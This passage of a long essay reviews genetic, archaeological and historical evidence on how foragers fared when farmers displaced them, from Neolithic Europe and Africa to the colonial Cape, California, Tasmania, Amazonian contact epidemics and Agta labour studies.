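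Suppose farmers settle ten regions in turn, and local foragers who join them make up a tenth of each founding population. By the tenth region, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the farmers' ancestry comes from the original farmers. Another 10 percent comes from local foragers, and the remaining 55 percent from foragers in the previous nine regions. Nine out of ten people in each founding population arrived as farmers, but a geneticist who saw 65 percent forager ancestry might conclude that farming had spread mainly by imitation. LaPolice and colleagues found the same effect over a wide range of learning rates, and they warn against treating unchanged ancestry as proof that nobody moved.

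Where farming began, though, there were no earlier farmers to move in, and local foragers took up farming themselves. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019) argue this for central Anatolia in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, as do Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) for East Asia in *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*. The foragers of Europe, by contrast, mostly met people who already farmed.

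### Replacement in Britain and Denmark

Farming reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, a thousand years after it reached the other side of the Channel. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, compared 6 people from before farming arrived with 67 from after. The foragers had no detectable farmer ancestry, while the farmers averaged about 74 percent and none had less than 56 percent.

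Most of the other quarter probably came from foragers on the continent rather than in Britain. Early farmers in Spain, who were related to the migrants' ancestors, already had forager ancestry. British farmers had only about 10 percentage points more, and they may have acquired much of that on the continent too. The only clear sign of recent mixing comes from western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille Cave seem to have had a forager ancestor about four generations back, though the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate itself.

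The change was also quick. Farmers reached central England, the last region sampled, about 60 to 390 years after they first landed in Britain, and forager ancestry did not rise afterwards. Brace and colleagues suggest that Britain may have had few foragers, or that the farmers arrived with two thousand years' experience of northern conditions and could thrive without local help.

Denmark has a much better record. Allentoft and colleagues sequenced 100 people covering 7,300 years. For about 4,500 of those years, the foragers were genetically one continuous population, even though their tools changed several times. Then, about 5,900 years ago, ancestry and diet changed almost at once. Between 10 and 35 percent of the new farmers' ancestry came from foragers, which is high for Europe, but most of that forager ancestry came from outside Denmark. Local forager ancestry was below about 10 percent,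 and only some farmers had any. It appears mostly in people who lived at least five centuries after the first farmers arrived, so a few local foragers, or people descended from them, probably survived somewhere for a long time.

Allentoft and colleagues say they don't know how the Ertebølle people, the last Danish foragers, disappeared. About a thousand years later, migrants descended from herders of the steppe north of the Black Sea replaced the local farmers, who contributed only 3 to 18 percent of the ancestry of the population that followed. The Dragsholm man did what Hanson advises and joined the winners early, but the farmers he joined were themselves replaced in fewer than fifty generations.

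### Where forager ancestry returned or never left

Elsewhere in Europe, forager ancestry fell sharply when farmers arrived and then partly recovered. Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues traced this change in 180 people from Hungary, Germany and Spain (*Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers*, 2017). Germany's first farmers had about 4 to 5 percent forager ancestry, and farmers there roughly a thousand years later had about 17 percent. In Spain the forager share reached 23 percent and then 27 percent. It rose more slowly in Hungary, although one early farmer there seems to have had one or two forager ancestors within the previous few generations.

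If the newcomers in Germany were unmixed foragers, they must have supplied about 13 percent of the later population's ancestry to raise its forager share from 4.5 to 17 percent. That is one forager for every six or seven farmers, a substantial number to join a society thought to have replaced them. But farmers from other regions who already had more forager ancestry could also have raised the share. Lipson and colleagues think much of the forager ancestry was fairly local, because farmers in each country most resemble foragers from nearby. At the Blätterhöhle cave in Germany, people with farming diets and people with foraging diets were still mixing about 6,000 years ago.

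Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, tested six accounts of this mixing by simulating the spread of farming along the Danube and comparing the results with 67 high-quality genomes. In the best-fitting account, mixing increased after farmers and foragers became neighbours. The increase lasted about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, but the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 136 generations. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) puts the average genome in Neolithic Europe at about 80 percent farmer and 20 percent forager.

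Some populations changed much less. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports 4,000 years of genetic continuity around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine, until the end of the Neolithic. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (2026) reports that forager ancestry also persisted in a region of northwestern Europe.

The eastern Maghreb, now Tunisia and northeastern Algeria, contrasts most strongly with Britain. At Doukanet el Khoutifa, a Tunisian village and cemetery, two people from an earlier genetic group had about 92 percent local forager ancestry, and three from a later group had about 76 percent. They had added herding to foraging, keeping sheep or goats and some cattle while still eating land snails as their ancestors had. Excavators have found no domesticated plants there. In Morocco, ancestry varied by site. Migrants from Europe supplied about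 80 percent of it at one site, while nearly all of it was local at another site of almost the same age. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* concludes that European migrants brought farming to the region and that local groups then quickly took it up.

Lipson and colleagues (2025) suggest that the eastern foragers were more numerous, or had survived a cold period about 8,200 years ago in better shape, and that fewer farmers came because the land was less suitable for crops. With five Neolithic people from one cemetery and one from another site, it's hard to choose between these explanations. Under any of them, foragers persisted where farmers had no overwhelming advantage.

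### The Bantu expansion

Farmers largely replaced foragers in parts of Africa as well as in Europe. People speaking Bantu languages began to move out of western Africa between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago, and farming accompanied the later stages of the movement. They reached eastern and then southern Africa within the last 3,000 years. According to *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups*, they "replaced, dispersed, or assimilated" the foragers who lived there, and the foragers would have experienced these outcomes very differently.

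According to *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages*, people who lived in Malawi between 8,100 and 2,500 years ago shared about 60 percent of their ancestry with southern African foragers. Very little of this ancestry remains in neighbouring Mozambique today. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimates that Bantu-speaking migrants contributed 97 percent of the ancestry of the people sampled in Mozambique and 99 percent in Angola. The Tsonga and Chopi of southern Mozambique have 3 to 4 percent of their ancestry from a source related to southern Africa's foragers, apparently from mixing about 1,300 years ago.

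These figures come from living people, so they include everything that has happened since the farmers arrived. They also average over exceptions, such as the BaTwa, who still have substantial ancestry from earlier foragers. *Ancient genomes reveal complex patterns of population movement, interaction, and replacement* used DNA from 20 ancient Africans to show that once-connected forager populations shrank and became separate. It also suggests that foragers by lakes and rivers resisted mixing with incoming herders, which would fit the thousand-year delay on Denmark's rich coast.

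### How often foragers joined

LaPolice and colleagues wanted to know how many European foragers took up farming or married farmers. Among 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago, farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres from Anatolia. The researchers simulated individuals who move a few kilometres a year, have children, compete with their neighbours for food and sometimes switch from foraging to farming. They then looked for the switching rate that best reproduced this decline.

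In the simplest version of the model, an area has *F* farmers and *H* foragers, and the number of foragers who switch each year is

*f* × *F* × *H* ÷ (*F* + *H*).

The best estimate of *f*, the learning rate, is about 0.001 a year. At the front of the expansion, where farmers are scarce, the formula is roughly *f* × *F*, so one farmer in a thousand converts a forager each year. Where farmers greatly outnumber foragers, it is roughly *f* × *H*, so one forager in a thousand switches each year. A forager who spent forty years surrounded by farmers would have had about a 4 percent chance of becoming one.

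Intermarriage would have the same effect on ancestry. If no forager ever learned to farm, the data imply that fewer than 3 percent of matings were between foragers and farmers. Each estimate assumes the other process didn't happen, so both are upper limits. The estimated learning rate stayed close to 0.1 percent when the team changed the map, the death rates and the speed of travel along coasts and rivers.

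This is evidence against the hope that most European foragers joined the farmers. It also suggests that Hanson's even split between incoming farmers and converted locals puts the share of converts much too high for Europe, though that share may be about right or even too low for places like the eastern Maghreb. But the result depends on the model's other assumptions. In the model, the land supports twenty times as many farmers as foragers, and foragers who don't switch lose out in the competition for food. LaPolice and colleagues therefore assumed that farmers would crowd foragers out, and estimated how many escaped by joining. As the paper acknowledges, "learning" in the model also covers foragers whom farmers forced to settle.

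### Two histories behind one ancestry share

An ancestry share, like Hanson's 50-50 estimate, describes the makeup of the resulting farming population, not the proportion of foragers who joined it. Suppose 9,000 farmers settle in a valley with 1,000 foragers. If all the foragers marry into farming families and everyone has the same number of surviving children, the later population will have 10 percent forager ancestry, even though every forager joined it.

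A second valley has 9,000 foragers. After the farmers arrive, 8,000 die and the remaining 1,000 marry into a population of 9,000 farmers. The later population again has 10 percent forager ancestry, even though 89 percent of the foragers died. Premise (3) could well be true of the first valley, where all the foragers were absorbed.

More DNA from the descendants wouldn't settle which history happened. Genetic diversity roughly indicates how large a population used to be, but a short catastrophe hardly affects it. A population that falls to 1,000 breeding adults loses about one part in 2,000 of its diversity per generation. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that the farmers along the Danube had about five times the foragers' effective population size, which is the number of breeding individuals who would account for the observed diversity. This number is usually far below the number of people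 alive. Such estimates help establish a population's long-run average size, but they can't show whether a particular group of foragers died out within fifty years.

The share of forager ancestry also depends heavily on when foragers joined the farmers. If 100 foragers join 100 newly arrived farmers, and the two groups have equally large families, half of the later population's ancestry will be forager. If 100 foragers join after the farmers have grown to 9,900, the share will be 1 percent, even if the farmers welcome all of them.

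Archaeology can sometimes show which valley a real place resembled. If Britain had few foragers, as Brace and colleagues suspect, their small contribution to later ancestry may not mean that many of them died early. Denmark is a bigger problem for me-too optimism, because the Ertebølle people had large settlements all along the coast, probably lived in them year-round, and still left hardly any descendants.

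An ancestry share also doesn't show how foragers who joined farming communities lived. A forager woman who married a farmer because she liked him would pass on the same DNA as one captured by raiders. The 92 percent in Tunisia is a good sign because it shows that local people had descendants, but their lives may still have gone badly.

### What might have removed the foragers

Faster population growth among farmers could by itself explain much of the change in ancestry. Suppose a region has 1,000 farmers and 1,000 foragers, and the farmers grow by 1 percent a year while the forager population stays level. After 250 years there are about 12,000 farmers, and the forager share has fallen from 50 to 8 percent without anyone dying early. Early farmers' higher fertility makes this plausible, at least while they still had empty land. But it doesn't explain why most of Europe eventually had no foragers,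 since the region in this example still has 1,000.

Loss of land is the most obvious way for a small share to fall to zero. If farmland supports twenty times as many people, a band of 25 foragers needs as much land as 500 farmers. Pollen from Lake Højby in eastern Denmark shows that the old forest shrank as soon as farming began, and by about 5,650 years ago people were clearing large areas for grassland. Early farming deposits also lie on top of many of the Ertebølle people's shell heaps. Either newcomers had taken over the best fishing places, or some of the old inhabitants were still there, using new pots. Even without a battle, foragers who lost their best ground could have gone hungry, had fewer surviving children or moved somewhere worse.

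Disease is harder to assess. Farmers lived closer together than foragers and had more infections, so they may have brought diseases the foragers had never been exposed to. Ancient DNA from plague bacteria shows that plague was widespread about 5,000 years ago, and Allentoft and colleagues think it may have weakened the farmers before the steppe migrants arrived. They cite no comparable evidence for the foragers a thousand years earlier.

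There is plenty of evidence of violence among Europe's early farmers but very little of violence between farmers and foragers. Central Europe's first farming culture ended in a period of massacres and mass graves about 7,000 years ago. At Talheim in southwestern Germany, attackers killed 34 men, women and children, many of them with stone adzes, which were farmers' tools. The victims were farmers too. Allentoft and colleagues conjecture that Danish foragers may have been used to armed conflict and kept farmers out by force for a time.

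A man found in a bog at Vittrup in northern Denmark may have been one of the few known victims of a killing between foragers and farmers. He died about 5,200 years ago from repeated blows to the head. His ancestry links him to foragers on the Scandinavian Peninsula, and the chemistry of his teeth suggests that he grew up outside Denmark. He might have been a captive, a trader or a sacrifice. His death came seven centuries after farming arrived, and it can't explain why the Ertebølle people disappeared.

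The lack of mass graves doesn't rule out enough killing to matter. If a population's births just balance its ordinary deaths, ten extra deaths a year per thousand people will reduce it by almost two thirds in a century. In a band of 25, that is one extra death every four years. An ambush, a fever or a spring food shortage could each cause that death, and most would leave no archaeological trace. Tsoupas and colleagues infer that competition between foragers and farmers was fairly weak, which counts against rapid extermination along the Danube. That inference is also consistent with a slow decline to which land, births, illness and occasional killing all contributed, though nobody can yet say how much each did.

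## What happened to foragers displaced in recorded history

There are no written records of what happened to the Ertebølle people, but for foragers whom farmers displaced in the last four centuries, historians have militia reports, missionaries' letters, censuses and court judgments. From these they can say roughly how many people died and often why. Most of the writers belonged to the side taking the land, and militia leaders had reasons to leave deaths out, so the number of recorded killings is generally a minimum.

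### The San of the Cape

The San are the foraging peoples of southern Africa. Khoikhoi herders and Bantu-speaking farmers moved into the region about 2,000 years ago and pushed many San into drier and more rugged country. The newcomers fought some San, married others, and turned to some as rainmakers and healers. The historian Mohamed Adhikari estimates in *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (2010) that about 30,000 San still lived in what became the Cape Colony when the Dutch East India Company founded a supply station there in 1652. His estimate rests partly on how many foragers such land could support.

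Dutch-speaking stock farmers, known as trekboers, spread inland over the next century. Their herds used up grass and water, and San bands responded by stealing or killing livestock and sometimes killing herdsmen. Farmers then formed mounted militias called commandos. A commando usually found a band by its fires, surrounded the camp at night and attacked at dawn. Few bands had more than eight men of fighting age, while a commando typically had 40 to 100 riders, whose muskets had more than twice the effective range of San arrows.

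The largest commando, in 1774, had about 250 men. It reported killing 503 San, capturing 239 and losing one settler. Three years later, the Company's government approved killing San wherever commandos met them. That same year, a San leader named Koerikei, who had once lived among colonists, clearly refused to consent to being displaced. Standing on a cliff out of musket range, he shouted to a commando, "What are you doing in my territory?" and said he didn't want to lose the land of his birth.

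Adhikari estimates that commandos killed 8,000 to 10,000 San between 1770 and 1800 and captured another 2,000 to 3,000, mostly women and children. The anthropologist Miklós Szalay argues instead that commandos mainly wanted workers, that they killed no more than 3,000 to 4,000 San in all, and that many San survived inside the colony as "Hottentots", the colonists' name for the Khoikhoi. Adhikari replies that the deaths from the 1774 commando and those in one district's incomplete records for 1786 to 1795 already total just over 3,000. According to figures that Szalay himself quotes, commandos killed about four San for every one they captured in those ten years.

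Adhikari makes the stronger case about deaths, but he accepts that many captives had descendants and that San ancestry in South Africa is more widespread than San identity. The captives were absorbed in a sense, though farmers could legally hold captured children as "apprentices" until the age of 25 and often kept them for life.

Britain took over the colony in 1795 and tried to stop the fighting. Its governor encouraged farmers to give the San livestock, looked for San chiefs to negotiate with, supported missions, and closed a large area called Bushmanland to colonists. According to the colony's records, official commandos killed 2,480 San in the decade before the takeover and 367 in the decade after. But none of the governor's four measures worked as intended. The San mostly ate the livestock, because they were hungry and had a duty to share food. They had no chiefs with the authority to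 make agreements for others. Missionaries opened eight stations for them and closed every one within a few years. Trekboers ignored the boundary of Bushmanland, which ran along imaginary lines between distant points in a semi-desert.

Bushmanland remained a refuge for the San mainly because farmers had little use for it. But in the 1850s, farmers found that merino sheep could live there, and a copper boom nearby raised the demand for food. Louis Anthing, a magistrate who investigated reports of massacres in 1861, estimated that no more than 500 San were left in the whole area. Farmers had shot many of the others, and many more had starved. Anthing proposed a new reserve and a magistrate based in the area. The government decided against the expense, and he eventually lost his job.

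Europeans weren't the only people who wiped out San bands. The Griqua and Korana, herders who had acquired guns and horses through colonial trade, also did so when bands raided their cattle or occupied good springs. The historian Robert Ross thinks the Griqua were more brutal than trekboers under British rule. Adhikari concludes that competition for land and water drove the killing more than racism did, though racism made it easier. If so, the case is evidence about herders and foragers in general, at least when the herders have guns.

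### California

Most of California's Native peoples lived on acorns, salmon and game, many of them in permanent villages. Their population had already halved under Spanish and Mexican rule, to about 150,000, when the United States invaded in 1846. By 1873, it had fallen to about 30,000. *Naming America's Own Genocide*, The Nation's review of Benjamin Madley's book on the period, cites his estimate that Americans directly killed between 9,000 and 16,000 of them.

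If the population fell by 120,000, direct killing accounts for roughly 8 to 13 percent of the decline. Disease, hunger, forced labour and falling birth rates account for the rest, but these were closely tied to the violence. Gold miners ruined the salmon streams and drove off the game, while settlers' cattle and pigs ate the grasses and acorns. When hungry people killed a cow, settlers took revenge on whichever Indians they could find. Survivors fled to places with even less food, where they were more likely to fall ill.

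Sherburne Cook, whose population estimates most historians still use, attributed 60 percent of the decline to disease. Madley (2008), in *California's Yuki Indians*, tested this on one people. Between 6,000 and 20,000 Yuki lived in and around Round Valley, north of San Francisco, in 1854, when the first Americans arrived and shot about 40 of them. Ten years later, an official counted 85 men and 215 women on the reservation there. Madley found no evidence of a deadly epidemic in those years. A federal agent who visited in 1856 saw nobody sick, though two years later he thought about a fifth had venereal disease, which would have reduced births. Settlers and militiamen killed Yuki, kidnapped women and children, and took over the valley where the Yuki got their food. Outsiders could have missed an epidemic, but the collapse can be explained without one.

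The law made things worse for California's tribes. In 1851 and 1852, federal agents signed eighteen treaties with 119 tribes, setting aside 7,488,000 acres for them. The Senate rejected all eighteen under pressure from Californians. Congress then authorised five reservations of up to 25,000 acres each, less than 2 percent of the promised area, and did not give the tribes title to the land. In 1857, the general commanding the army in the region decided that his troops had no right to keep settlers off the reservations or to stop settlers from taking women and children away.

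Indians could not testify against whites in California's state courts. The state also paid for much of the killing. Ashley Riley Sousa (2016), reviewing Madley's book, puts the state's spending on militia campaigns at over $1.3 million, of which the federal government repaid more than $1 million. Officials at the Cape could plausibly say that they were too weak to control the frontier, but California's officials had money and soldiers and used them against the Indians.

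### Tasmania

Something similar happened in Tasmania, but faster. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when British settlers arrived in 1803. Sheep farmers took over the grasslands where they hunted, and fighting was at its worst in the late 1820s. In the early 1830s, a government agent persuaded or forced most of the survivors, about 200 people, to move to Flinders Island, where the majority soon died, largely of respiratory disease. Only 47 were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847. Colonists later wrongly declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct. Thousands of people today descend from them, many through women who had lived with seal hunters on the smaller islands.

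The descendants of Australia's original inhabitants are still worse off than other citizens, more than two centuries after settlers and their sheep began displacing them. Although Australia is one of the richest countries in the world, their life expectancy is about eight years shorter than that of other Australians.

### First contact in Amazonia

Disease can devastate a small group even when nobody intends to harm it. In the early 1960s, about 300 Hitnü, a semi-nomadic people in Colombia, came out of the forest, attracted by the axes, knives and cloth that settlers had given to another group. A rancher let them settle on his land, partly to protect them from armed men. Measles arrived in 1964 and killed about 100 of them within days, according to *History of the measles epidemics in Colombia*. The Hitnü had chosen contact, but they can't have known that this was a likely result.

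Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 such epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of them. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32 people, or 18 percent, within a year. The average death rate was higher, at 25 percent, because some outbreaks killed nearly everyone. (Many of these societies already grew some of their food, so the figures describe isolated peoples in general rather than foragers alone.)

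Isolation makes such epidemics worse. Measles needs a steady supply of people who haven't had it, so it dies out in a small community once everyone has recovered or died. If it doesn't return for fifty years, almost nobody alive has any immunity. People of every age then fall ill together, leaving no one to hunt, cook or look after the children. Native Amazonians' low genetic diversity may also weaken their defences, but because survival improved rapidly, Walker and colleagues think immunity, medical care and living conditions are major factors.

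Death rates fell with time since peaceful contact, roughly according to

*M* = 0.26 × *e*^(−0.036*t*),

where *M* is the share of people an epidemic kills in a year and *t* is the number of years since contact. This gives 26 percent at contact, 13 percent after about nineteen years, and under 1 percent after a century. The curve explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. Separately, death rates fell as the twentieth century went on. Walker and colleagues' model gives 24 percent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 percent for one in 2015.

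The Aché of eastern Paraguay, who foraged full-time until the 1970s, show how much medical care matters. About 560 Northern Aché were alive in 1970, and 369 in 1980. Most of the deaths were from infectious disease, in the years when the Aché left the forest and settled. *The Ache and Guarani* describes a long dispute about who was to blame. In 1980, David Maybury-Lewis and James Howe found no explicit government policy of extermination, but concluded that failing to protect indigenous people amounted to a policy of destroying them.

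Some Aché bands had hardly any deaths after contact. When one band of 25 made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when chest infections turned into pneumonia, and one person died. The following year, a missionary family contacted another group of 35 and stayed to care for them, and none died. At the median rate of 18 percent, about eleven of those sixty people would have died. These are two small groups, and Kim Hill, one of the paper's three authors, was on site within weeks of the 1978 contact. Still, the difference is large, and what happened when carers left supports his explanation that care prevented deaths. Catholic missionaries looked after another Aché community for a year, then went on holiday in 1975, and many people died. In Peru, dozens of Yora died within a few weeks of their missionaries going on leave.

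Groups that survive contact can grow quickly. Walker and colleagues report growth of nearly 4 percent a year within a decade of contact, partly because epidemics mostly kill infants and old people, sparing adults who can still have children. At that rate, a group that has lost a third of its members regains its old size in about ten years. Baker, Hill and colleagues (2015) reconstructed one such recovery in *Microdemographic Determinants of Population Recovery among the Northern Aché*. However, these growth rates exclude groups that died out, which would lower the average.

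More than 50 isolated societies remain in Amazonia. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues that peaceful contact with them need not be devastating if outsiders keep up medical care and food supplies. That is probably right medically, but it depends on someone paying a team to stay in a remote forest for years or even decades. Walker and colleagues describe existing health care in such places as underfunded and meagre.

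### Removals and court rulings

In recent decades, governments have removed foragers to make way for wildlife reserves, and some have sued. Britain created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1961, when it ruled what is now Botswana, partly so that San could keep hunting there. Botswana's government moved most of them out in 1997 and 2002. In December 2006, the country's High Court ruled that they had lawfully possessed the land and that the government had removed them without their consent.

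The judgment let some people go home, but the government applied it only to those named in the case and made others get permits. The court had not required the government to restore services, and the government refused to let the returning San use the borehole that had supplied their water. They sued again, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal allowed them to use the borehole and drill new ones at their own expense. The legal scholar Alexander Paterson counts both decisions as victories for the San, but those who returned to the desert had no reliable water supply for the more than four years between the two rulings.

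The Batwa of southwestern Uganda, who number about 6,000, used to live in forests now famous for gorillas. Farmers cleared part of the forest, and officials then evicted the Batwa from the rest to protect the wildlife. According to Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for indigenous land rights, the Batwa had never been the threat to the forest. In *United Organisation for Batwa Development In Uganda*, decided on 19 August 2021, Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled for the Batwa. Onyango Advocates' *Constitutional Court Orders Affirmative Action in Favour of Indigenous Batwa People*, an account by the Batwa's lawyers, reports that all five judges agreed that the Batwa had an interest in the land and that the state had evicted them without adequate compensation. The judges found that this had left them landless and destroyed their "identity, dignity and self-worth as a people".

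The ruling entitled the Batwa to affirmative action but didn't immediately give them any land. Forest Peoples Programme's *Landmark judgement in Uganda highlights conservation's difficult history* reports that the attorney general and the wildlife authority appealed within weeks. While the appeal was before the Supreme Court, a spokesman for the wildlife authority told Global Press Journal, "We have no compensation plan for them." The Batwa's lawyer expected them to get some money and limited access to the forest, perhaps after several more years.

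In 1999, the ≠Khomani San of South Africa, a group of about 1,000 people, obtained roughly 26,300 hectares in and around a Kalahari national park through a land claim. Before that, some of them had been living in squalor on a white-owned game farm, performing "traditional Bushman life" for tourists.

### Who survived in numbers

About 100,000 San live in southern Africa today, by Adhikari's figures, but nearly all are in Botswana and Namibia, where much of the land was too dry to attract many farmers. In South Africa about 7,500 people identify as San, and some 6,000 of those are recent immigrants. Blakemore notes in a History.com article that California now has the largest Native American population of any US state and 109 federally recognised tribes. Many of those people belong to tribes from elsewhere in the country, so the total overstates how far California's own peoples have recovered.

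A population can also recover without regaining its former way of life. Some Aché on reservations now farm and still hunt in the forest, a better outcome than most in this section. San captives at the Cape may have many descendants, but very few identify as San, and none live as foragers in the old Cape Colony.

Bantu-speaking farmers did best at the Cape, where colonists conquered them but generally did not exterminate them. The Khoikhoi did badly, but colonists valued their labour, which Adhikari thinks partly protected them. Being useful as workers protected people less in California, where the demand for labour encouraged slavers to kill parents and sell their children.

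### How well these cases fit the Neolithic

Premise (3), that displaced foragers fared tolerably or consented, is false for most of the people described here, but that doesn't show it was false in Neolithic Europe. The first farmers had no guns, horses or governments to pay for militias, and no distant buyers for their wool. A trekboer could claim thousands of hectares of pasture and sell meat in Cape Town, whereas a Neolithic family could use only as much land as it could work. Early farmers may have carried new infections, but these were probably less unfamiliar to the foragers than measles was to people in the Americas, because the farmers and foragers lived on the same landmass.

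The Cape is only a rough test, but its history suggests that guns, markets and states turned a slow displacement into a fast one. The San lived alongside herders and farmers without guns for well over a thousand years and survived, though often on worse land. After the Dutch arrived, independent San society lasted about two centuries. Slow displacement wasn't necessarily harmless, though. In Mozambique, where the newcomers were also farmers without guns, hardly any forager ancestry is left.

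The modern cases are therefore a poor guide to the Neolithic, but a better guide to what happens when people meet a far more capable party, as humans might if AI surpasses them. In 1774, the foragers lost 503 people and the other side lost one settler. Neolithic farmers with stone adzes never had an advantage like that over foragers with bows. The removals in Botswana and Uganda also fit this comparison, even though their purpose was conservation, because in both the stronger side decided it had another use for the land.

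Greater capability sometimes helped foragers. Antibiotics, which neither San healers nor trekboers could have provided, saved Aché lives in 1978. But the Yora died when their missionaries went on leave, and the San of Bushmanland lost their refuge once sheep could live there. In both cases the weaker people could not make the protection last.

Historians also tend to write about catastrophes, so the best-documented cases may be worse than average. Adhikari warns against treating destruction as inevitable, citing the San of Botswana's Ghanzi district, whose communities survived alongside commercial stock farmers.

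## How living foragers fare beside farmers

Like the San of Ghanzi, other foragers have lived for generations beside people who farm or herd. The Agta of the northern Philippines trade fish for rice with their farming neighbours, and several peoples of the central African forests have dealt with nearby villages for centuries. Researchers can time these people's work, weigh their food and test their blood, which nobody can do for the Ertebølle people. The results help show how much displaced foragers lost when foraging ended and whether farmers could have left them in peace.

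### The original affluent society

Before the 1960s, most anthropologists thought that foragers had to look for food nearly all the time. Marshall Sahlins, in *The Original Affluent Society* (1972), argued that they worked less than people in industrial countries and usually had enough. He called a society affluent if its people could easily satisfy their material wants, either by producing a lot or, as he thought foragers did, by wanting little. Foragers had a practical reason to want little, since a family that keeps moving camp has to carry whatever it owns.

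Sahlins relied mainly on two studies of how people spent their time. In 1948, an expedition to Arnhem Land in northern Australia recorded the work of two small camps, one for fourteen days and the other for seven. Adults averaged four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. In 1964, the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks recording work in a camp of !Kung, a San people, at Dobe in Botswana. Adults there hunted and gathered for about 15 hours a week by Sahlins's calculation, or 20 by Lee's later one. This brought in 2,140 calories per person per day, and Lee estimated that they needed 1,975.

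David Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, collected the objections to both studies. The Australian study was practically staged, since the researchers had persuaded the nine adults to live off the land for its fourteen days. The adults came from a mission station, where people normally ate flour, rice and sugar. By the fifth day, several of the men were so tired of the food that they walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice, and the researchers apparently had to talk them out of eating it. The camp also had no children to feed. Sahlins himself had warned against drawing general conclusions from this study.

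Lee's study ended in early August, so it missed the lean season that lasts until October. His famously short work week also left out cooking, fetching water and firewood, and making tools. Most people would count these tasks as work, and when Lee later added them, the total more than doubled, to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Lee fairly pointed out that people in industrial countries do about 40 hours of housework and shopping on top of their jobs.

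Hunger is a bigger problem for the thesis. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung, found them very thin and often hungry at all times of year. They rarely starved outright, but she thought hunger contributed to many deaths from infection. In 1974, high winds destroyed most of the nut crop that one !Kung group depended on. By August people had practically stopped looking for food because they said there was nothing worth hunting or gathering, so a time study that month would have recorded a lot of leisure despite the shortage. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a later reanalysis of the 1960s data from Dobe, concludes that people's nutrition there was precarious at best.

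Kaplan's case is stronger on hunger than on leisure. Howell also saw a lot of leisure in !Kung camps, even in the worst season, so Sahlins was probably right that foragers don't work constantly. But neither of the two main studies he relied on timed any farmers, so we can't tell from them what people gained or lost by giving up foraging.

### Work among the Agta

About 10,000 Agta live along the coast and rivers of northeastern Luzon. People in some camps live almost entirely by foraging, while those in others mostly work in rice fields. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) could therefore compare Agta camps with each other rather than, say, desert foragers with highland farmers. They recorded what everyone in a camp was doing four times a day, making 10,706 observations of 359 people in ten camps.

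On average, adults spent 29 percent of daylight working outside camp, 24 percent on chores, 12 percent on childcare and 35 percent at leisure. With twelve hours of daylight a day, that makes about 55 hours of work a week, including chores and childcare, and 29 hours of leisure.

The camps differed in how much of their outside work was something other than foraging, from none of it to 80 percent. Most of this other work was farm labour, though it included jobs such as cutting rattan to sell. Dyble and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten camps and found that leisure fell by 1.85 percentage points of daylight for every 10 percentage points of non-foraging work. Between the two ends of the range, the loss comes to

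0.8 × 18.5 = 14.8 percentage points,

or about 12 hours a week. Women bore most of it. The same calculation for women alone gives a loss of about 19 hours, and the University of Cambridge's summary reports that women in the most agricultural communities had half as much leisure as women in communities that only foraged. Men's leisure showed no clear change, though with ten camps the study could have missed a fairly large one. The researchers suggest that women can take over farm work more easily than hunting or fishing, which take years to learn.

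Few of these Agta own rice fields. They mostly plant, tend and harvest for other people, so the study is about foragers becoming farm labourers, whereas the first farmers kept their own crops. But modern wet rice gives up to three harvests a year and is probably far more productive than early farming, so the first farmers may have worked even harder for each meal. The Agta may also have gained more food from the extra hours, which a study of time alone would not show.

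Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, found that men's work rises from about 45 to 55 hours a week as they shift to fully commercial labour, while women's stays close to 55. Men took on the extra work, the reverse of what happened among the Agta. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports that traditional farmers burn more energy a day than foragers. But *Physical Activity and Modernization among Bolivian Amerindians* found that the Tsimane, who grow crops and also hunt and fish, were about as active as foragers. Farming sometimes meant more work and sometimes about the same, but there is little sign here that it meant less.

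### Illness, births and deaths

Agta who settle down are ill more often than those who keep moving. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) tested the blood of 345 Agta and found more viral and worm infections in settled camps (*Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*). Child mortality was 63 percent higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. Yet settled women had more children, about 7.7 each compared with 6.6 among mobile women, according to *Demography of grandmothering*. Page and colleagues concluded that the extra births outweighed the extra deaths, so settled mothers had more surviving children.

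This is the pattern that Bocquet-Appel inferred from prehistoric cemeteries, observed here in one living people.

The gain in surviving children was probably small, though. Suppose a mobile mother has 6.6 births and loses a quarter of her children. She raises about 5 and buries between one and two. If a settled mother has 7.7 births and her children are 63 percent more likely to die, she buries about three and raises about 4.6, slightly fewer than the mobile mother. Page and colleagues compared individual mothers and adjusted for age, so their result is better evidence than this calculation from averages, but a large advantage still seems unlikely. Even a settled mother who raises more children may also bury more.

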